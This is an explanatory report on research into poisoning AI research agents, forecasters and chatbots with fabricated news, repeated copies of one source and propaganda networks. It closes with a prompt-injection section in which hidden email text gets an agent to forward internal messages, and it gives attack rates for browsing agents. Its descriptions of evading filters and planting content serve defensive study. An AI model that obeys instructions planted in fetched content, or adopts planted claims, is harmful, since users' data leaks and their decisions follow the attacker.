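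The topic also affected how often false claims appeared in reports. Among runs that retrieved the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports included invented roadside-assistance services, depending on the system, while 0% to 30% included invented cryptocurrency investments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to treat an unknown cryptocurrency as suspect. In a later test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, the altered text reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all its reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

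The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial systems without planting text on the real web, so they looked only at what those systems cited. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations went to pages with user posts, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini cited one video about cancelling an internet contract in 19 reports. Citations don't include every page a system has read, so OpenAI's system may have used more of these pages than it cited. But the difference suggests that web research doesn't have to rely heavily on them.

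### What does blocking these pages cost?

The simplest defence is to block sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight large sites of this kind in Co-STORM. Pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations per report fell from 14.9 to 12.9. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to make up the difference.

Blocking reduced measured quality only slightly. A model that graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth gave them an average of 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues still describe blocking as harmful to quality, because these scores may not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. A grader may give a fluent report a high mark even if it no longer includes what customers said about trying to cancel a contract.

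Blocking also has gaps because it covers only the sites on the list. An attacker can still publish a new website or alter a page on a smaller forum. An agent may lose little by doing without users' posts when it researches an official rule or a medical treatment, but those posts may be most of the evidence about which local restaurants are good.

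## Do forecasting systems that read more news resist fake news better?

Some forecasting systems search the news once and make one forecast, while others run dozens of searches and average the forecasts of several agents. Researchers can give both kinds the same questions and the same false story. Once the outcomes are known, they can check whether the false story made a forecast wrong or happened to make it right.

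Reading the news helps these systems a great deal when nobody is attacking them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents search separately. The system averages their forecasts, and a supervising model looks into their disagreements. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 64 live prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Averaging helped much less. On an older set of questions, the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.114, compared with 0.118 for a single forecast.

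In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems of this kind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies partly on extrapolation.

### One fabricated article

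Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how a single false news article affects forecasting systems that search the news. Their attacker knows the question and can publish an article, but can't see the model or its searches. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. Each article reported an invented event that favoured one side. In one case, a system predicted that Disney shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After its search found a story about an invented $2.5 billion fine, it predicted a 2.4% fall.

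Zhang and Stadie compared a simple system, which searches once and gives the model five passages, with two that search widely: the AIA Forecaster, whose authors include Stadie, and xAI's Grok system. The Grok system averages eight forecasts, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA and Grok systems from their published descriptions and had all three systems search the same frozen news archives.

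The adoption test put the false article at the top of what the system read. The exposure test added the article to the archive and let the system search for itself. A reversal is a forecast that moved to the attacker's side after opposing it.

| Questions | System | Reversals when forced to read the article | Runs in which its own search found the article | Reversals with its own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
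| Stocks | Single retrieval | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| Stocks | AIA | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Stocks | Grok | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | Single retrieval | 51% | 23% | 16% |
| Sports | AIA | 31% | 88% | 22% |
| Sports | Grok | 33% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | Single retrieval | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Politics | AIA | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Politics | Grok | 77% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | Single retrieval | 83% | 28% | 30% |
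| Economic releases | AIA | 62% | 89% | 46% |
| Economic releases | Grok | 69% | 83% | 57% |

The systems that searched widely nearly always found the false article. They were usually less likely than the simple system to adopt it, but not by enough to make up for the extra exposure. They did not have fewer reversals in any category.

The exposure figures come from small archives, each with at most 4,521 short passages from two weeks of news. On the open web, a false article would compete with far more articles. The real AIA Forecaster also uses commercial search and a collection of high-quality news, where an outsider may find it hard to place a false article. The 90% is therefore not an estimate for the commercial systems. Zhang and Stadie didn't test those because that would have meant planting false financial news on the web.

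The adoption figures for stocks may also be too high, because the researchers kept only articles that moved the forecast of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They didn't apply this filter to the prediction-market questions, where forced reading still reversed 74% of the simple system's opposing forecasts, compared with 82% on the full set of stock questions.

### Why did wide search not pay off?

On stocks, the AIA Forecaster and the simple system both ended with 33% reversals, but for different reasons. A stock forecast can change sides by chance, because many forecasts are close to zero and the model's answers vary from run to run. If e is exposure, a is the reversal rate after reading the article, and f is the rate without reading it, the overall reversal rate is

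ea + (1 − e)f.

For the simple system, f was about 20% on stocks, so the formula gives 0.17 × 80% + 0.83 × 20%, or about 30%. More than half of that is due to chance. The AIA Forecaster found the article in 88% of runs, so the article probably caused most of its reversals.

On the prediction-market questions, f was only about 5%, so chance obscures the results less. For politics, the formula predicts 32% for the simple system, and the measured rate was 31%. The AIA Forecaster reversed twice as often, at 63%.

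The same formula predicts nearly 50% for the AIA Forecaster on stocks, well above the 33% that Zhang and Stadie measured. This is probably because they counted a run as exposed if any of the ten agents found the article, whereas in the forced test all ten read it. When only a few agents find a false story, the other agents' forecasts can still outweigh theirs in the average.

Averaging forecasts protects very little when all the agents have read the article. The article changed 60% of the simple system's stock decisions, 39% of those made by single AIA agents and 34% of the AIA Forecaster's final ones. Most of this drop comes from each AIA agent reading about 22 passages instead of five. Zhang and Stadie also ran the simple system eight times on each question and took the median. When every run had the article, 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it reversed, so eight forecasts were no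 safer than one, which is the problem of shared evidence in voting theory.

The choice of model can also cancel the benefit of reading more. When both wide-search systems ran on Grok 4.20, forced reading reversed 96% of the AIA Forecaster's opposing stock forecasts and 93% of the Grok system's, compared with 97% for a single call to the same model.

The AIA supervisor was best placed to catch the problem. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But its forecast replaces the average only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs with forced reading. When the system did its own searches, the supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those replacements moved the forecast towards the false article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had found the article again.

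Varied searches are more likely to find a planted story because different queries match different ways of telling it. With the simple system, increasing the number of versions of the article from one to eight similar ones raised exposure only from 21% to 28%. But four versions written from different angles, such as company earnings or the wider economy, raised it from 25% to 59%. Ten agents with ten sets of queries have much the same effect, because they vary the searches instead of the articles.

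However, plenty of genuine news can keep a false article out of the search results. On 19 questions about whether a price would pass a given level, the simple system found the false article only 5% of the time, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. When forced to read the article, the system reversed 88% of the forecasts that contradicted it.

Some agents adopt much less of what they find. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) measured exposure and attack success separately for a Bitcoin trading agent that received false news every day. According to Zhang and Stadie's summary, misinformation reached the agent far more often than it changed a decision.

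### Would any new article have done the same?

For comparison, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article that the system hadn't retrieved in the same top position as the fabricated one. Genuine articles changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of prediction-market decisions, while fabricated ones changed 64% and 52%. On stocks, the typical forecast moved by 0.2 percentage points after a genuine article and 1.0 after a fabricated one.

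This rules out the mere presence of a new document as the main cause. It doesn't show that false news persuades models more than true news, because the genuine articles weren't chosen to report equally dramatic news about the question. A real $2.5 billion fine should change a forecast for Disney. The model's mistake was to treat the report as true when it had little to check the report against.

The models had some ability to detect the fabrication that they didn't use when forecasting. When shown one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, four models flagged 98% of the false passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, they identified it 94% of the time. Yet while forecasting, the simple system gave the invented event as a reason in 95% of cases and questioned it in 6%. The research agents showed a similar gap, since they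 had identified misleading documents when checking was their only task.

### Two false articles that disagree

Zhang and Stadie tested whether a forecaster becomes less certain when it reads two contradictory reports. On 41 stock questions, they added a second false article arguing that the stock would move in the opposite direction. They counted a forecast as "no call" if the predicted move was too small to act on.

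| What the simple system read | Forecast follows the first article | No call |
|---|---|---|
| No false article | – | 68% |
| First false article | 86% | 30% |
| First false article and its opposite | 44% | 31% |

The opposing article roughly halved the attacker's control, but forecasts were still less cautious, with the typical one 1.9 times as large as without any false news. For Texas Instruments, one model predicted a 4.0% rise when a story about a supply deal came first and a 6.5% fall when a story about a lawsuit did. Across all the questions, the advantage of coming first was smaller, at about nine percentage points.

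The models' explanations mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. The prompt didn't allow the model to refuse a numerical answer, which may have discouraged hedging, but it did allow a number close to zero, and the models gave one most of the time when there was no false news. In the AIA Forecaster, some agents' forecasts cancelled each other out, and the share following the first article fell from 79% to 53%. Even so, it made no call in 61% of cases, compared with 76% without an attack.

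Adding a genuine second article gave no protection. The forecast followed the false article 87% of the time with the genuine article and 86% without it.

### Why average accuracy hides the harm

The simple system predicted the direction of share prices correctly 52% of the time after forced reading, up from 48% without an attack. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so a user who tracked only the system's accuracy would see nothing wrong.

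But the attacker also has to guess how the price will move, and guessed right on 96 of the 183 questions. On those, the false articles raised the system's accuracy from 46% to 86%. On the 87 questions where the attacker guessed wrong, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. The gains and losses largely cancelled out because the attacker was right about half the time. The system's accuracy had come to depend on the attacker's, and anyone trading on its forecasts would mostly have been following the attacker's guesses.

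Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern on questions from ForecastBench, where accuracy rose 29 points when the attacker was right and fell 25 points when the attacker was wrong. The effect was weaker for forecasts further ahead. Among the simple system's forecasts that disagreed with it, one article reversed 72% of the seven-day forecasts and 54% of the 30-day ones.

A false story can improve a forecaster's score. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), 85% of the forecast events didn't happen, and the models tended to overestimate their chances. When the attacker planted articles suggesting that the events would not happen, one system's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217, even though the attack pushed 62% of its above-50% forecasts below 50%. When the articles argued that the events would happen, the score worsened to 0.451.

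### More planted articles, fewer honest ones

Lu and Zhang used 500 ForecastBench questions and an archive of 17.4 million news articles, which is much more realistic than Zhang and Stadie's archive. But their models were much weaker, being old, open models with only seven or eight billion parameters. All three forecasting systems scored worse than they would have by giving every event a 15% chance.

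Each system wrote several search queries, rated the articles it found for relevance, summarised the most relevant ones and took the median of five forecasts. The planted articles argued that the event would happen. The table shows how many forecasts then moved from below 50% to above it.

| Planted articles | Forecasts moved above 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

The first article had most of the effect, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests of research agents. But part of the effect came from the amount of news, because these small models gave higher probabilities whenever they had more articles, even without an attack. Lu and Zhang therefore ran a control with five balanced articles on the same topic, which moved 30% of the forecasts above 50%. The one-sided content of the five planted articles accounts for the remaining 44 percentage points. The balanced articles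 were also generated and could contain invented events, so the comparison isolates the effect of the articles' slant but not the effect of their being false.

In Lu and Zhang's system, a planted article reached the initial search results 84% of the time, despite the size of the archive. Zhang and Stadie's simple systems found planted articles much less often, in 2% to 15% of runs on the full set of stock questions. Much of the difference is probably because Lu and Zhang's system kept 20 search results instead of five and its attacker wrote articles that closely matched the question.

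One system had a stricter relevance filter, which kept at most five articles instead of ten, and its prompt included an instruction to be sceptical of single-source reports. Without an attack, it forecast better than the looser system, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.250. But five planted articles shifted its forecasts more, by an average of 22 percentage points compared with 18, after subtracting the effect of the balanced articles.

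The stricter filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the planted ones. The planted articles had been written for the question, so the model rated their relevance at 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for the genuine ones. About 4.1 of up to ten articles were planted with the loose filter, compared with 3.7 of up to five with the strict one. Filtering for relevance can therefore undo the benefit of a wide search, which dilutes planted articles with genuine ones.

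Adding irrelevant news doesn't help either. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave a trading agent one false report along with up to 240 other headlines. The false report changed the agent's decision every time, however many headlines they added. The extra headlines repeated twelve items of general market news. None contradicted the false report, and the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the test is weak evidence of how a current model would weigh a real rebuttal.

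### How well do the defences work?

Lu and Zhang tried isolate-then-aggregate, a defence in which the model makes one forecast from each article and one from no article, and the median is the final answer. With one planted article, only 18% of forecasts moved above 50%, close to the 12% to 13% that did so by chance. With five, 52% did, because most of the roughly seven forecasts then came from planted articles. The guarantee for such votes implies this limit. Without an attack, the defence also improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because it removed the models' tendency to raise their forecasts as they read more.

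Their other two defences were easier to get around. Accepting only the 2,000 most common publishers stopped articles from obscure sites, but not the same articles under a false publisher name. A filter for text that is unusually predictable to a language model removed every planted article at first. When the researchers generated less predictable text, the filter caught only 31% of the articles, and the attack moved 67% of forecasts.

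Zhang and Stadie tested a version of isolate-then-aggregate in which each of eight runs searches a separate eighth of the archive, so a single false passage can reach only one run. The system then reports the median forecast. They also tested a filter in which the model checks each passage and discards those it classifies as fabricated. Each defence worked well against one invented article. In the forced test, the filter cut reversals from 74% to 23%.

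The filter removed 99.7% of fully invented articles but only 35% of genuine articles in which the researchers had altered one fact. Altered articles were less damaging, reversing 32% of opposing forecasts, but the filter didn't lower that figure. The divided archive had the opposite weakness and failed against several differently written articles, which could reach several runs. The next table shows how often forecasts reversed when the systems searched for themselves. About 9% of forecasts reversed by chance.

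| Planted in the archive | Divided archive | Divided archive and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| 4 invented articles with different angles | 38.5% | 10.6% |
| 1 altered genuine article | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 versions of an altered article | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 versions | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 versions | 25.9% | 17.9% |

Together, the defences reduced reversals to about the chance level against four articles, but not against 16. The last row is based on only 42 questions. The increase in reversals from four to 16 versions is statistically clear, but the difference between 17.9% and the chance rate isn't.

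These defences also change forecasts when there is no attack. With both in place, 29% of decisions differed from those of the undefended system, compared with 9% when the researchers reran that system. The share of forecasts too weak to act on rose from 62% to 76%. The filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages, and each forecast took 48 model calls. Zhang and Stadie found no clear loss of accuracy, though their tests couldn't have detected a loss of a few points.

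Part of this drawback may be unavoidable. Dividing the archive reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third, because a report that only one run has seen has little effect on the median, whether it is true or false. A forecaster with this protection will be slower to react to real news that only one outlet has reported.

Most systems that search widely also can't use the divided archive, because they can't split the open web into eight parts. They could assign different websites to different agents, so that one false page reaches only one agent, but neither study tested this.

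## Can models tell independent sources from one source repeated?

Sending different agents to different websites can limit the effect of one false page, but not of a false story that appears on many websites. To resist such a story, a model has to work out how many of the reports are independent.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and that a news report of it is three times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. After n independent reports, the odds that the claim is true are

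(1/4) × 3ⁿ.

One report raises the probability that the claim is true to 43%, and three independent reports raise it to 87%. But if two of the three automatically copy the other, they would have repeated it whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 43%. A copy adds evidence only if its publisher would have been less likely to reprint a false story.

Applying this rule requires knowing where each report got its information. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) lists clues that journalists use, including agency credits, outlet ownership, publication times, and errors or quotations shared by several reports. A model given only a few passages of text may have none of these clues.

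Copying is common in ordinary news. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues matched 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because many articles' near-copies were not in the sample and the matching software misses thoroughly reworded copies. Of 150 matched pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 ran the same syndicated piece.

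### Which sources do models favour?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models, all now old, choose between conflicting sources. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick the right one. The sources were invented too, so the models couldn't rely on the reputation of a real newspaper or agency.

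The researchers made 7,440 such pairs and showed each one in both orders, because many models favour a particular position. They measured preference by how much the source names changed the probability of an answer:

preference for A's source = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources).

For example, suppose a model gives table A's answer a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 60% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user. The model's preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Subtracting the unsourced probability removes any tendency to favour the answer for other reasons.

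All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. These are reasonable defaults when a model has no other information about a source, but an attacker can make up a name or a follower count.

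### Repeated text or more sources?

The models' preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's table with a conflicting one from a social media user, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table below shows the average shift in preference from the baseline of one table per side.

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
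|---|---|
| The same table twice, both from one user | 30.0 points |
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users as its source | 6.2 points |

All the models came to favour the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. They still favoured the government's answer when the social media table appeared once with two names on it.

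The models responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an additional source. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, because a user who says the same thing twice adds no new evidence, while a second user who agrees might. The models' weak response to the second user may be defensible, since one user could have copied the other, but their strong response to one user's repetition isn't.

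Metales and colleagues found that outlet names can matter more when nothing contradicts the claim. They tested four models, all now old, on 80 false claims about invented people. They showed the models reports from invented outlets and asked whether each claim was true. The next table shows how often the models accepted the claims. Without any report, they accepted at most 1%.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
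|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Three copies persuaded Llama 3.2 3B only when they carried three outlet names. When Schuster and colleagues tested the same model, repetition by one user was enough to shift its preference. The results may differ because choosing between two conflicting answers is a different task from accepting or rejecting a single claim, and because a probability can reveal shifts that don't change a yes-or-no verdict. In both experiments, the model failed to treat copies as a single source.

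### Does it help to label copies?

A note saying that the reports shared a source had no significant effect on the two smaller models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted too strongly. Three copies of one story should count for about as much as one report. Gemini accepted a single report 64% of the time, but it accepted none of the claims when three copies came with the note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the same note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

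Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such notes even when they gave no instruction. A table that listed the same wire story as the origin of all three reports cut acceptance to 1%. But a false note that the copies were independent didn't raise acceptance. This model would therefore be hard to fool with a claim of independence, but a false claim of copying would easily make it reject true news.

Without a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted differently worded reports more often than identical ones. Different wording doesn't make reports independent, so this result doesn't show that the model can tell independent sources from copies. When Metales and colleagues also let the model answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Copies therefore still made the model more likely to accept a false claim, and an attacker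 could persuade it more often just by rewording them.

### Can training or filtering remove the effect?

Schuster and colleagues first tried a prompt that asked models to assess the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition. It helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. Training minimised

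0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(repetition),

where D measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities are from the original model's answers to the version without repetition. The 0.2 term keeps the model's existing preferences in place, and the 0.8 term penalises it for being swayed by the repeated table.

Together with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source was set against information with no source. However, the model's preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original level. When the government source was set against a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so its effect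 carried over to new kinds of source.

However, the training teaches a model to ignore a repeated table, which is much easier than recognising that two different articles have the same origin. The researchers tested it only on one small model with identical tables. They acknowledge that deleting the duplicate would have worked just as well in that setting.

Metales and colleagues tried deleting duplicates in a harder case. Software that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. So they added a test that compares names, dates, numbers and quotations, and counts a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from a shared source,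 because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The table shows the share of false claims phi4 accepted.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% |
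| Rewrites with invented details added | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints is too favourable, because the researchers used the same software to find those reprints. The result for rewrites doesn't have this problem. Filtering lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points. It lowered Llama 3.2's by 10 points, because repetition had also been persuading Llama of true claims.

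Filtering did not help against outlets that coordinated on a lie without copying each other's text. A determined attacker would probably choose this method, since it takes little more effort than copying. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an attacker did something similar by disguising pages as the work of an institution, a news outlet and a forum.

### When does a source's reputation matter?

The experiments on source reputation changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Models preferred government and newspaper sources, but Lu and Zhang found no effect when they changed the publisher's name on planted articles in a forecasting experiment. Zhu and colleagues found that deep-research agents adopted more false conclusions when these came from prestigious institutions.

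| Study | Task | Models | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Choose between two conflicting facts | 13 open models, 3 to 72 billion parameters | Source names on otherwise identical tables | Models favoured institutions |
| Lu and Zhang | Forecast from summaries of several articles | An open model with 7 billion parameters | Publisher names on identical articles | None |
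| Metales and colleagues | Judge one claim that nothing contradicts | Two small open models and two Gemini models | Reuters, AP and BBC News in place of invented outlets | No increase, and sometimes a decrease |
| Zhu and colleagues | Write a long research report | Three large open models and Gemini Deep Research | Whole documents, written for each institution or style | More adoption from prestigious institutions and papers |

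Differences between models probably don't explain the conflict, because Lu and Zhang's forecaster ran on Qwen2.5 7B, one of the 13 models that favoured institutions in Schuster and colleagues' tests.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. Schuster and colleagues made the two facts equally plausible, so the source was the only reason to choose one over the other. Lu and Zhang's forecaster read five planted articles that all supported the same conclusion, so changing their labels didn't put a reputable source on the opposite side. The system also summarised articles before making a forecast, and the summaries may have omitted the publisher's name. A forecaster might give more weight to publishers if it read two contradictory articles, one from a news agency and one from an unknown blog, with both names visible.

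Zhu and colleagues generated new text for each institution and style, so they didn't isolate reputation in the same way. A document in the style of a research paper may contain methods and figures that a social media post lacks. Adoption was 61% for papers, 53% for blogs, 44% for news articles and 37.5% for posts. Reputation doesn't easily explain why blogs were adopted more often than news articles, so the form of the document probably had its own effect.

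Attributing identical reports to well-known news organizations can even make models less likely to accept them. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. The names made no difference when the reports were worded differently. One possible reason is that rival news organizations rarely publish identical text.

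### Do chatbots repeat widely copied propaganda?

The Pravda network is a real-world example of one source repeated across many websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, describes about 150 "seemingly independent" websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says they spread 207 false claims. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

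In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. The questions were based on 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022, according to The Decoder.

NewsGuard also regularly audited how often chatbots repeated false claims in the news, which allows a rough comparison between the periods before and after most chatbots could search the web. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated a false claim in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The Decoder reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same year. If all the remaining answers debunked the claim, debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%.

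Chatbots gave more false answers partly because they answered questions they would previously have refused. But false answers also rose as a share of the questions answered, from 26% to 35%. This doesn't show that search made chatbots easier to mislead. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had also changed the chatbots to decline fewer prompts, and the questions they used to decline may have been the hardest. The false claims in the news had also changed.

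Later results are somewhat better. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28%, based on 11 chatbots and ten false claims. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, for a total of 180 answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

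NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if the chatbot rejected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted as failures only answers that didn't challenge the false story at all, and search pages on which every relevant result repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines on this measure, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

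Chatbots sometimes try to trace a claim to its origin. ChatGPT wrote that the reported number of signatures on a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI did worse with a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

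### Flooding or gaps in coverage?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots cite these sites mainly on topics that reliable sources have hardly covered, where a search finds little besides the propaganda. If so, the 33% figure may reflect a lack of reliable coverage more than the effect of flooding the web with copies.

Researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. Five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, three covered claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five matched obscure details in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers cited a Pravda site in support of the false claim.

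All 34 citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. None appeared in the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims, as we would expect if gaps in coverage caused the citations. But three questions are a very small sample, even when repeated. The researchers had also written the obscure questions to match Pravda stories, so it isn't surprising that searching for those details led to Pravda.

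Most of the false answers also don't clearly fit either explanation. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have read such sites without citing them, learned the claims in training, or just guessed wrong. An audit of citations can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it provides little evidence about whether propaganda has affected a model's training.

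Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard defends its leading and malicious prompts by saying that some real users ask such questions. That is a good reason to include them, but with them included, the overall rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user sees a false answer. The defence also doesn't address the complaint about scoring.

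NewsGuard's explanation for why others get different results is more convincing. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and once debunks appear, chatbots begin to cite them. This supports the idea that gaps in coverage matter, because a new false claim has few rebuttals. The timing may also help explain why Alyukov and colleagues found so few false answers, since they reused questions from a report that had already drawn wide attention to the claims.

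Flooding can also fill gaps in coverage. Lawfare describes how a story can do this by spreading through fringe sites, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network deliberately targets them, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the topic. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps even if it doesn't target them.

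When a topic has no other coverage, extra copies of a claim may matter mainly because they make a search more likely to find one. In Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests, versions of a story written from different angles were much easier to find than near-identical ones. The deep-research tests suggest that a single page, once found, is often enough to mislead an agent. An audit could check this by comparing equally obscure false claims that appear on different numbers of sites, and recording separately how often chatbots find each claim and how often they accept it.

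## Does reading more pages expose an agent to more hidden instructions?

Reading more pages may expose an agent to more hidden instructions, with little chance that honest pages will counteract them, because honest pages can contradict a planted claim but not a hidden instruction.

### Why can a web page give orders?

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The developer's rules usually come first, followed by the user's request and then whatever the agent fetches, such as emails or web pages. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to obey some parts and only read the others, but nothing in the model enforces this learned behavior. An agent can also carry out instructions in an email, which an ordinary email program can only display.

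Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report it published with the model in September 2026. An attacker sends an email with hidden text asking for a month of internal messages. When the user asks for an inbox summary, an agent that falls for the attack forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who uses an agent.

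The honest emails in the inbox don't protect the agent, however many there are. None of them addresses whether to forward the messages, so none contradicts the hidden text. One success can also be enough, because the agent can't take back messages it has sent, whereas it can drop a false claim from a report when a later page refutes it.

A lot of honest text might still help an agent resist a hidden instruction by making the instruction less prominent. Anthropic's tests don't vary how much honest text surrounds an attack, so they can't show whether it does.

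### Attack rates for browsing agents

Anthropic tests its browsing agents in 110 environments, each containing an attack that the agent is certain to see. The results therefore measure how often agents follow the hidden instructions they see, but not how often they would come across such instructions. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker makes ten attempts in each environment, and a program checks whether the agent followed the hidden instructions.

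| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
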